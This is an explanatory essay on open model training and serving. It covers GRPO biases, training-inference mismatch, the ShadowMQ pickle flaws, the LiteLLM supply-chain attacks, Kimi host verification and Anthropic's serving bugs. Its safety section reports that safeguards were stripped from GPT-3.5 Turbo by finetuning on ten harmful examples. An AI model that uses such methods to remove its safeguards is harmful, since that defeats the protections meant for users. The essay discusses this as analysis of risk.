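Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that two of the divisions in this formula distort those weights. The first is the division by answer length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Because this weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, the model's wrong answers tend to grow. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

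The second distortion comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Compare a hard question, which the model answers correctly once in eight attempts, with one it answers correctly four times:

| | One right in eight | Four right in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Right answer, before and after dividing | 0.875 → 2.65 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Wrong answer, before and after dividing | −0.125 → −0.38 | −0.5 → −1 |

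The division triples the advantages for the hard question but only doubles them for the other, so the hard question counts about 1.5 times as much as it otherwise would. A question that the model gets right seven times in eight has the same standard deviation, so it gets the same boost. Extra weight is harder to defend for an easy question like that than for a hard one.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. In their tests on a small Qwen model, it kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. Its drawback, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), is that updates vary more from batch to batch.

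This changed how researchers interpreted the increasing length of DeepSeek R1-Zero's answers during training. Many people had taken the increase as a sign that the model was learning to reflect, but some of it may have come from the length bias.

Liu and colleagues also checked five public code libraries that implement PPO, an older method. All five (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. The practice likely comes from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answer lengths differ, so the same division creates a bias.

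The formula in the papers was correct, so nobody could have found this mistake by reading them. Publishing the code made it possible to find and fix the mistake. But the mistake predated GRPO and had reached five projects before anyone reported it, so publishing code does not guarantee that someone will check it.

### When the engine and the trainer disagree

Another fault arises because reinforcement learning uses two programs. A serving engine such as vLLM generates the answers, because it is fast, and a trainer such as Megatron computes the changes to the weights. Both programs load the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but in practice the probabilities differ.

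The main cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Serving engines and trainers use different kernels, which add numbers in different orders, so they get slightly different results.

In August 2025 Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the gap could be large. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0. This breaks the method's assumption that the model being trained also generated the answers.

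Small differences can also add up, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the trainer's figure is 0.1% higher for every token, the difference over 1,000 tokens is

$$1.001^{1000} \approx 2.7$$

Over 10,000 tokens, a modest length for an Olmo 3 Think answer, the gap would be a factor of about 22,000. Real differences go in both directions and largely cancel. If each were 0.1% up or down at random, the typical gap over 1,000 tokens would be only about 3%. The danger is therefore greatest when the errors go in the same direction or a few are very large.

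*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) offers the clearest evidence that the mismatch can ruin a training run by itself. The researchers built VeXact, an engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with vLLM and once with VeXact, changing nothing else. With vLLM, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose to 0.293 but began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.067. With VeXact, it reached 0.534.

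The damage can be hard to notice. In a GRPO experiment on a smaller model, the reward began to fall while the usual measure of how far a model has moved still looked normal. A team without an exact engine to compare against might well blame its data or settings.

### Importance sampling and batch-invariant kernels

The cheaper remedy is to leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the engine gave a token 50% and the trainer gives it 40%, the weight is 0.8, because the engine chose that token more often than the trainer's version of the model would have. A token with 1% in the engine and 10% in the trainer would get a weight of 10, and a few such tokens could dominate a batch. Yao and colleagues therefore put a ceiling $C$ on the weight:

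$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{trainer}}}{p_{\text{engine}}},\ C\right)$$

The ceiling makes training steadier but leaves some of the error uncorrected. The method, truncated importance sampling, spread quickly through open code. Yao and colleagues first published it on 5 August 2025, and by 22 August they listed five frameworks that had added it, including verl and OpenRLHF. The conference abstract *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* adds that the method stabilises training even when the engine stores numbers at very low precision. The verl guide *Rollout Correction* now covers a wider set of corrections for differences in precision and between engines.

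These weights solve only part of the problem. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each weight corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which the engine also generated. In some experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), importance sampling only delayed the collapse.

The right correction also depends on the cause. Besides rounding, the engine may be using old weights, because many systems let it keep writing while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested both cases on a very small model that was learning arithmetic puzzles. They also tried score centering, which subtracts the part of the update that comes from the mismatch and not from differences between good and bad answers. The table gives the percentage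 of test puzzles solved after 40 steps:

| Correction | Engine with 8-bit numbers | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

With no mismatch, the model solved 46.5% of the puzzles. Rounding errors stay about the same size throughout training, so a fixed correction handles them well. With old weights, the error grows at every step, and the trainer's updates make it worse. The old-weights test was extreme because the engine kept its original weights for all 40 steps. The test set was also small, with only 64 puzzles. For both reasons, I trust the pattern more than the exact figures.

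Batch-invariant kernels prevent the rounding differences by always splitting a calculation the same way and adding the pieces in the same order. Ordinary kernels split it differently depending on how many requests they handle at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels in 2025, and VeXact builds on them. DeepInfer's features for repeatable output serve a similar purpose.

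These kernels are slower because they can't switch to the fastest arrangement for each batch. Two programs can still produce different results unless both use the same kernels and model code, so VeXact's developers also installed their kernels in the trainer.

### The fixes in Olmo 3

Ai2 took most of its changes to GRPO from other groups. Several came from DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025.

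| Change in Olmo 3 | Purpose | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch | Removes the length bias between answers | DAPO |
| Don't divide by the standard deviation | Removes the difficulty bias | Liu and colleagues |
| Truncated importance sampling | Corrects for the gap between vLLM and the trainer | Yao and colleagues |
| Replace groups in which every answer got the same score | Avoids wasting training on answers with nothing to compare | DAPO, with a more efficient method from Ai2 |
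| Allow larger increases than decreases in a token's probability | Lets unlikely tokens become common faster | DAPO |

The first change would give every token the same penalty, whether it is in the 100-token answer or the 1,000-token one. The divisor still changes from batch to batch, so it isn't the constant that Liu and colleagues recommended.

Ettinger and colleagues do not list batch-invariant kernels among their changes. Ai2's trainer already spent most of its time waiting for answers, and slower kernels would have lengthened the wait. Ai2 accepted more mismatch in return for speed. When the engine loads new weights in the middle of an answer, it keeps the KV cache from the old ones, so a single answer can come from several versions of the model.

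Olmo 3 provides little evidence about how much the importance sampling helped. Ai2's first training run for the 7B Think model used neither importance sampling nor mid-answer updates and took about 15 days. A second run with both took six days and performed about as well. The importance sampling may have offset the extra mismatch from the updates, or it may not have mattered much at that model size.

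Olmo 3 shows that an open project can benefit from the work of outside researchers, in this case Liu's and Yao's groups, who did not work for Ai2. They published corrections that were simple enough to add to Open Instruct within months. Closed laboratories could use the same corrections just as easily, without revealing whether their own code had the same faults.

### Random rewards

Open models and code also allowed researchers to test whether the rewards in these experiments mattered. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics but assigned the rewards at random. The model's score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and earlier Olmo models.

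Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out abilities that Qwen already had. Liu and colleagues had found signs of this a few months earlier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost zero on five mathematics tests when they used DeepSeek's template (the fixed wording around each question), but averaged 38.2% with no template. Training that began with the wrong template could therefore raise scores a lot just by recovering the performance the model already had with no template.

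Another possible cause, according to Ettinger and colleagues, is that Qwen's later training data included the test questions. Outsiders can't check this directly, because Alibaba released the weights without the data. Ai2 created RL-Zero partly for this reason. Ai2 removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning prompts and the earlier training data, so researchers can be more confident that a gain doesn't come from the model having already trained on the answers.

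*Spurious Rewards* needed downloadable weights from several developers, because testing only Qwen would have suggested that random rewards work in general. It also needed training code that the researchers could change, because they traced part of the effect to GRPO's clipping rule by switching it off. Several of its authors, including Shao and Li, later worked on Olmo 3.

### The safety objection to published pipelines

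Critics of open release worry that a published pipeline spreads capability, because someone who has downloaded a strong model can use the pipeline to make it better at a chosen task. Olmo 3's 32B Instruct model, for example, scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after finetuning and 57.9 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Nothing restricts Open Instruct to Ai2's own models, so a group with enough GPUs could adapt it to stronger weights from another developer.

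Publishing a training pipeline can also make safeguards easier to remove. The finetuning data for the 32B Think model includes about 86,000 examples from safety datasets, under 4% of the total. Ai2 labels these examples clearly, so anyone who repeats the training can leave them out.

The usual reply is that open weights already allow this. A base model has had no safety training, so there is little to remove, and removing the safeguards from a finished model is cheap. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues did it to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, using ten harmful examples and OpenAI's own finetuning service, without access to the weights or the training code.

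I find this reply convincing about safeguards but much less convincing about capability. Ten examples can make a model willing to help with something, but they don't teach it a difficult skill. A good reinforcement learning recipe might, and weights alone don't provide one. But Olmo's gains came in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and it is unclear how much the same code would help with laboratory work that no program can check. The critics' argument depends on how much a published pipeline adds for an attacker who already has a strong open-weight model, and neither result measures that.

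Supporters also argue that safety researchers need the intermediate checkpoints. For example, Olmo 3's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 during the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, although the prompts for that stage had no safety category. The model may have learned to follow instructions about refusals more exactly, or the tests may reward some change in style. A researcher with only the final weights could not tell when the change happened or which data caused it.

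Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 chose these examples itself, and they don't establish that public release was necessary. A developer could support much of the same work, with less risk of misuse, by giving checkpoints and data to selected researchers under an agreement, but the developer would then decide who had access. Ai2's models are also fairly small, so their safe publication so far is weak evidence about what would happen if a leading laboratory published the pipeline for its strongest model.

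## ShadowMQ: one security flaw copied across serving engines

A security flaw spread among serving engines much as the length bias reported by Liu and colleagues had spread to five public reinforcement-learning libraries. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) reported that software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the start-up Modular, along with vLLM and SGLang, all received internal messages in the same unsafe way. Some of the projects had copied the code from one another. Lumelsky works at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs.

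### Why the pattern is dangerous

A serving engine usually runs as several processes, often on several machines. One process accepts users' requests, others run parts of the model on different GPUs, and they constantly exchange messages. Many engines use a free library called ZeroMQ to carry these messages.

The sender has to turn its data into bytes, and the receiver has to rebuild the data from them. A format such as JSON can describe only basic data such as text, numbers and lists. Python's own format, pickle, can rebuild almost any Python object, because a pickle message can name functions for the receiver to run. Anyone who can send a pickle message to a program can therefore run commands on its machine. The commands run while the program is still unpacking the message, before it can check the contents.

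This is harmless if only trusted processes can send messages. But the ZeroMQ connections in the engines Oligo examined did not check the sender's identity. An attacker who could reach a connection over the network could read users' prompts, steal the weights or use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

The mistake is easy to make because the Python version of ZeroMQ includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* describes the function as about eight years old and quotes one of the library's maintainers, who thought Meta's use of it on an open connection was unsafe. The maintainers then added a clear warning to the documentation.

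### Who fixed it

Oligo found the first case in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. It told Meta on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix 11 days later. Oligo then looked for the same pattern in other projects.

| Project | Public disclosure | Severity out of 10 | Outcome by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | 6.3 (Meta) or 9.3 (the security company Snyk) | Fixed by replacing pickle with JSON |
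| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | April 2025 | 8.8 or 9.3 | Fixed by requiring each message to carry a code made with a secret key |
| vLLM | May 2025 | 8.0 | Old engine core unfixed, but no longer the default |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | No score | Fixed by replacing pickle with a safer format |
| SGLang | November 2025 | No score | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | November 2025 | No score | Unfixed |

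Most of these dates and outcomes come from Lumelsky. The 8.0 and 8.8 scores come from The Hacker News (2025), and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) is dated 29 April.

Lumelsky counts vLLM's flaw as fixed. But according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old core, because the repair would have been invasive and vLLM had stopped using that core by default in version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. The flaw affected only installations that split a model across several machines, so a hospital with a single vLLM server was not exposed to it. On the affected installations, an attacker first had to take over the main machine or redirect traffic on the local network.

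Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this count doesn't show how many vulnerable engines were exposed. Lumelsky demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any attacks by criminals.

### Copied code, but not copied warnings

The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence that Nvidia copied the code is weaker, since its engineers could have chosen the same convenient function independently. Oligo could search these projects without permission, and it could trace SGLang's code to vLLM from the comment in the file.

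Attackers could have made the same search from October 2024, when Meta's fix became public. A security advisory warns users of the named project but does not automatically reach maintainers who copied its code. Seven months passed between the disclosures for Llama Stack and vLLM.

The pattern has since appeared in LMCache, an open program that lets several machines running engines such as vLLM share their KV caches. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described the same combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and no check on the sender, with a severity of 9.8. The oldest affected version dates from October 2025, a year after Meta's fix. By default, only programs on the same machine could connect, but LMCache's example for clusters accepted connections from any network, and its official container ran with full administrator rights.

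OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reported that a fixed version was available by 16 October 2026, and that it also changed the example and dropped the administrator rights. In May, MITRE (2026) listed another flaw of the same general type in TensorRT-LLM.

### What outsiders can know about closed engines

Outsiders can't search a closed engine this way, even if it contains flawed code copied from vLLM. DeepSeek's private engine probably lacks the flaw, unless its engineers later added newer code from vLLM. Its copy of vLLM was already more than a year old in April 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists the flaw as starting with version 0.5.2, which came out in July 2024.

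A company that sells only hosted access has little reason to publish an advisory, because its customers have nothing to install. It can also patch all its servers at once, whereas some users of a public engine never update. So if a closed lab has published no advisories, it may have had no such flaws, fixed them quietly, or never looked for them.

A customer who runs a closed, compiled engine on-premises can see which network connections it opens and block them. Beyond that, the customer depends on the vendor's description, which may be incomplete. According to the GCVE (2025) entry for TensorRT-LLM, an attacker needs "local access" to the server, but Lumelsky describes connections that work over a network. TensorRT-LLM's source is public, so a customer's engineers can check whether an attacker needs local access.

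Secrecy makes flaws harder for attackers to find, at least until someone steals the code or reverse-engineers the compiled program. The amount of protection is hard to measure, because flaws that nobody has found don't appear in any database.

### Break-ins in 2026

On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that hosts open models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker then reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. NEAR AI fixed its servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project.

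NEAR AI sells confidential computing, in which the chip hides a program's memory from the company that operates the machine. This protection didn't help because the attacker's code was running inside the protected area and could have observed users' requests. A few weeks earlier, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) had listed an SGLang flaw with a severity of 9.2, but nothing published so far connects it to the break-in. NEAR AI has not linked the break-in to ShadowMQ either.

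Attackers can also tamper with the software before customers install it, which is called a supply-chain attack. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to various models and holds the access keys for them. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, says the attackers in March used a token they had stolen through the security scanner Trivy. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers linked the data stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

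*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains the October attack. In May, LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to gain owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the program, started a release from one stolen account and approved it from another.

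Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised version. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen passwords for Amazon's cloud.

Open source code gave little protection here, because the release system had taken the program from somewhere other than LiteLLM's public repository. Closed software has the same weakness, as in 2020, when attackers hid malicious code in official updates to SolarWinds' network-management product. LiteLLM's paying customers escaped the October attack because they download from a separate private registry.

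### Whether AI-assisted flaw-finding helps maintainers

AI models can now search code for flaws like these. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), about its work with OpenAI, argues that this makes rapid repair essential. JFrog sells software-security tools, and its researchers also found the LMCache flaw. Older automated methods are improving too. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) applies fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail.

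Finding more flaws helps only if someone has time to check the reports. The day before the LMCache disclosure, one GitHub user opened six other security reports against the project. The maintainers had confirmed none of them when The Hacker News wrote about them, and one concerned a default setting they had already changed in the next version. It is not known whether the user had help from AI, which makes such reports much easier to write in bulk.

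Suppose a project receives 50 reports, of which 10 are genuine, and a maintainer needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours, or 10 hours for each real flaw. If every report included a draft repair and a test that reproduces the fault, each check might take half an hour, or 2.5 hours for each real flaw. The quality of the reports therefore matters more to maintainers than the number of flaws an AI tool can find. Engineers from many companies can share this work on vLLM, but a small research project like Sarathi-Serve may have nobody to do it.

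The evidence on serving software doesn't show whether AI has saved maintainers more time than it has taken up, but it suggests that hurrying has risks. LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve each release. The company had relaxed this rule in the week of the October attack to send out bug fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

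### Running an engine on-premises

A company that runs its own engine has to do the security work that a hosting provider would otherwise do. It needs a list of the exact versions it runs and someone to read the advisories for them. The public databases don't always agree. For the vLLM flaw, GitLab recommends upgrading to version 0.10.0, but according to NVD the maintainers decided against a fix. OSV (2026) published its entry from the Python advisory list 14 months after the disclosure. SGLang's flaw, which was only partly fixed, had no CVE number (the standard identifier for a security flaw) in November 2025, so a scanner that relied on those numbers would have missed it.

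It's therefore also worth following each project's own security page. A paid supplier may get earlier warning. Red Hat (2025), for example, logged the vLLM flaw 40 days before it became public.

vLLM releases a new version every two weeks, so a hospital that updates once a quarter falls about six releases behind. That delay can leave it exposed to flaws even in code it never chose to use. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw connected with one of Nvidia's vision models that let outsiders exhaust a server's memory. vLLM had reached version 0.30.0 a month before the article appeared, so sites that updated regularly already had the fix.

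At an air-gapped site, staff have to download each update elsewhere, check it, test it with their own models and carry it in. They should also keep the old version, since an upgrade can break something or change a model's answers. Checking the digital signature isn't enough, because LiteLLM's official release system had signed the malicious version. Waiting a week before installing routine updates would have worked better, because the malicious version was on Python's public package index for less than two hours and the malicious container images were available for about two and a half.

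But waiting is dangerous when attackers already know about a flaw. Many companies keep approved packages in an internal store such as JFrog's Artifactory. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attacks on a flaw in Artifactory began days after its disclosure. The flaw could give an attacker administrator rights, which would let them replace packages that staff would later carry into an air-gapped network.

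JFrog released fixes for all six supported branches on the day it disclosed the flaw, 28 August 2026. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) reports that versions 7.104 and older received no fix, because JFrog supports each version for only 18 months. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to act. A sensible rule is to delay routine updates but install urgent fixes at once on any machine an attacker could reach.

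Limiting who can reach the engine gives a site more time. Connections between the engine's processes should accept messages only from the same machine or a private network, and the engine should run without administrator rights. An access key alone may not be enough. In *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, Chaudary (2026) set a key on vLLM 0.33.0 and found that two of the server's web addresses still answered without it. Putting a separate web server in front, with a short list of permitted addresses, fixed this. An air gap keeps out attackers on the internet, but not an employee or an infected laptop on the internal network.

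## Moonshot's Kimi: does a model behave the same on someone else's servers?

A hospital that runs its own engine also has to check whether the model behaves as it does on the developer's service. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, learned in 2025 that its earlier model, Kimi K2, often behaved differently on other servers. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them, so it competes with hosting companies that run the same weights. After users complained about uneven results, Moonshot released a test that compares any deployment with its own service and published the scores of named hosts.

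### Templates and parsers

Most of the complaints concerned tool calls, which are structured requests, such as for a web search, that a model writes and the surrounding software carries out. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test on K2 using vLLM 0.11.0. With the published weights, vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

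The engineer traced most of the gap to the chat template, a short program that comes with the weights and formats the conversation for the model. The prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but the template adds it only if the engine passes a particular setting. Moonshot's code accepted that setting without listing it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only listed settings, so it dropped this one without an error message. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and K2 often continued the text instead of replying.

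Blank messages caused a second fault. When an earlier turn contained a tool call but no text, vLLM converted the blank text into a list with one blank item, and the template copied the list into the prompt, including its brackets.

The third fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output. Kimi labels each call with an ID such as "functions.search:2". If earlier messages from another system had IDs like "search:0", K2 sometimes copied the shorter form. The parser then discarded the whole call because the ID had no full stop. Moonshot's service renames old IDs before K2 reads them, which nobody could have learned from the weights.

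After Moonshot corrected the template and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, valid calls rose to 1,007. But 318 calls still failed, some because K2 called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer. If a request offers only a search tool and a calculator, the Enforcer rules out any token that would begin the name of a different tool. So part of K2's reliability came from software that Moonshot had not released, although it was working with vLLM's developers to add the Enforcer there.

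### Settings, precision and kernels

Sampling settings control how the engine picks each token from the model's probabilities. The most important is the temperature, $T$. If a token has probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Moonshot tested one version of K2 at a temperature of 0.6 and the later K2 Thinking at 1.0. A host that kept the old setting for the new model would turn an 80–20 probability split between two tokens into 91–9. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking. Moonshot's own service now enforces the right settings whenever the model reasons before answering.

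Hosts can also save memory by quantizing the weights, or rounding them to fewer bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each but only about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding after training can lower quality. According to NVIDIA's model card, Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit weights from supervised finetuning onward, so hosts can use the official files without rounding them again. Buyers of smaller hardware often download files that a third party has compressed further. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines files of this kind that are in public registries but don't work at all.

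Kernels that aren't batch-invariant add small rounding differences, and a kernel bug may appear only in long answers or at certain batch sizes.

Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* argues that most quality faults come from the server's frontend, the code that applies the template and parses the output, rather than from quantization, which users tend to suspect first. Baseten sells hosting, so it has some interest in defending quantization, but the vLLM case supports its view.

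### How the verifier scores a host

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the replies with those of the official service. It first checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{calls on the same requests}}{\text{host's calls} + \text{official calls}}$$

After the repairs, vLLM made 1,325 calls and the official service made 1,274. Both made calls on about 1,086 of the same requests, which gives an agreement score of 83.6%. A perfect score isn't achievable because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot's own service, tested against itself, averaged 84% for K2-0905, the September 2025 version, and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot accepts scores above 80% for K2-0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

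The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Service | K2-0905: same requests | K2-0905: valid format | K2 Thinking: same requests | K2 Thinking: valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 100% | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | Acceptable | 100% | Acceptable | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Acceptable | 100% | Acceptable | 86.9% |
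| Novita | Acceptable | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Together | Acceptable | 72.0% | Acceptable | 84.6% |
| Baseten | Acceptable | 72.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chutes | Acceptable | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
| vLLM | Acceptable | 76.0% | Acceptable | 87.2% |
| SGLang | Acceptable | 73.1% | Acceptable | 95.5% |

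Together and Baseten scored about the same on format for K2-0905 as the two public engines, and may well have been running similar software without anything like the Enforcer. Groq's calls were all valid, but it made too many of them on the wrong requests, so fixing the format would not have helped. DeepInfra's results show that a good score on one model did not guarantee a good score on the next.

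The test can pass a call that has the right format but contains a useless search query. It also treats Moonshot's own service as correct, so a host loses points whenever its model sensibly declines to make a call that Moonshot's model made. Half of the test requests are public, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test queries and send them to a better model.

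### From K2 to K3

It is hard to say how much hosts improved as a result of Moonshot publishing their scores. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, a summary of an earlier version of the results, gives Groq 89.39% and AtlasCloud 48.93%. By November AtlasCloud was acceptable and Groq was not, but Moonshot had apparently changed the measure by then.

With K2.6 in April 2026, Moonshot replaced the verifier with a wider set of six tests. The first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings. Others cover image input, tool calls and programming. Another uses competition mathematics problems with long answers and is meant to expose KV cache faults and damage from quantization. Moonshot published its own scores as targets, including 98.4% on the mathematics problems. The full set took about 15 hours on 16 Nvidia H20 GPUs, which would cost roughly $480 at $2 per GPU-hour.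 Moonshot also began giving hosts early access to new models and sending fixes to vLLM and SGLang.

For K3, the best figures come from an independent tester. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that runs three tests on each host and on a copy of the model that it operates itself, then expresses the host's score as a percentage of the copy's. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 11 services:

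| Score relative to the reference copy | Services |
|---|---|
| 101% | Parasail, Together |
| 100% | Moonshot, Modal, Nebius |
| 99% | Amazon Bedrock, Makora |
| 98% | Baseten |
| 97% | DigitalOcean, Fireworks |
| 95% | Databricks |

Differences of a point or two are probably due to chance. The index can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores, but hosts that had done badly on tool calls, such as Together and Nebius, now matched the reference on a composite that includes tool calls. Moonshot's early access probably explains much of this. Baseten ran the verifier repeatedly before K3's launch to check that its speed improvements had not made the answers worse, and contributed fixes for tool calls to SGLang.

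Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot has since announced a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, and promised to release its weights on 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro service at 99%.

Some hosts of other models still fall short. When Artificial Analysis launched the index, the lowest-scoring hosts produced about half as many tokens as the reference, which suggests that they limited answer length or reduced reasoning effort. A customer would see shorter, cheaper answers and might not suspect a fault.

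### Anthropic's three bugs

A developer that runs its model only on its own systems can have the same problem. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and has to keep the answers equally good on all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three faults in its serving software made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

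| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| A compiler fault on TPUs | 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

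The routing fault began small, but on 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

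The wrong TPU setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The compiler fault had a longer history. Claude computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Probabilities of 40.12% and 40.08% are identical in that 16-bit format but not in 32 bits, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. Occasionally the engine dropped the most likely token. Anthropic's engineers worked around this in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes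 returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. The fault could disappear when an engineer switched on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why users could report the faults but not find them

If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a tester would need to send about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one misrouted reply. The tester would then have to distinguish that reply from an ordinary bad answer. Users couldn't see which chip or server had handled their request, and they had no copy of the weights to run elsewhere for comparison.

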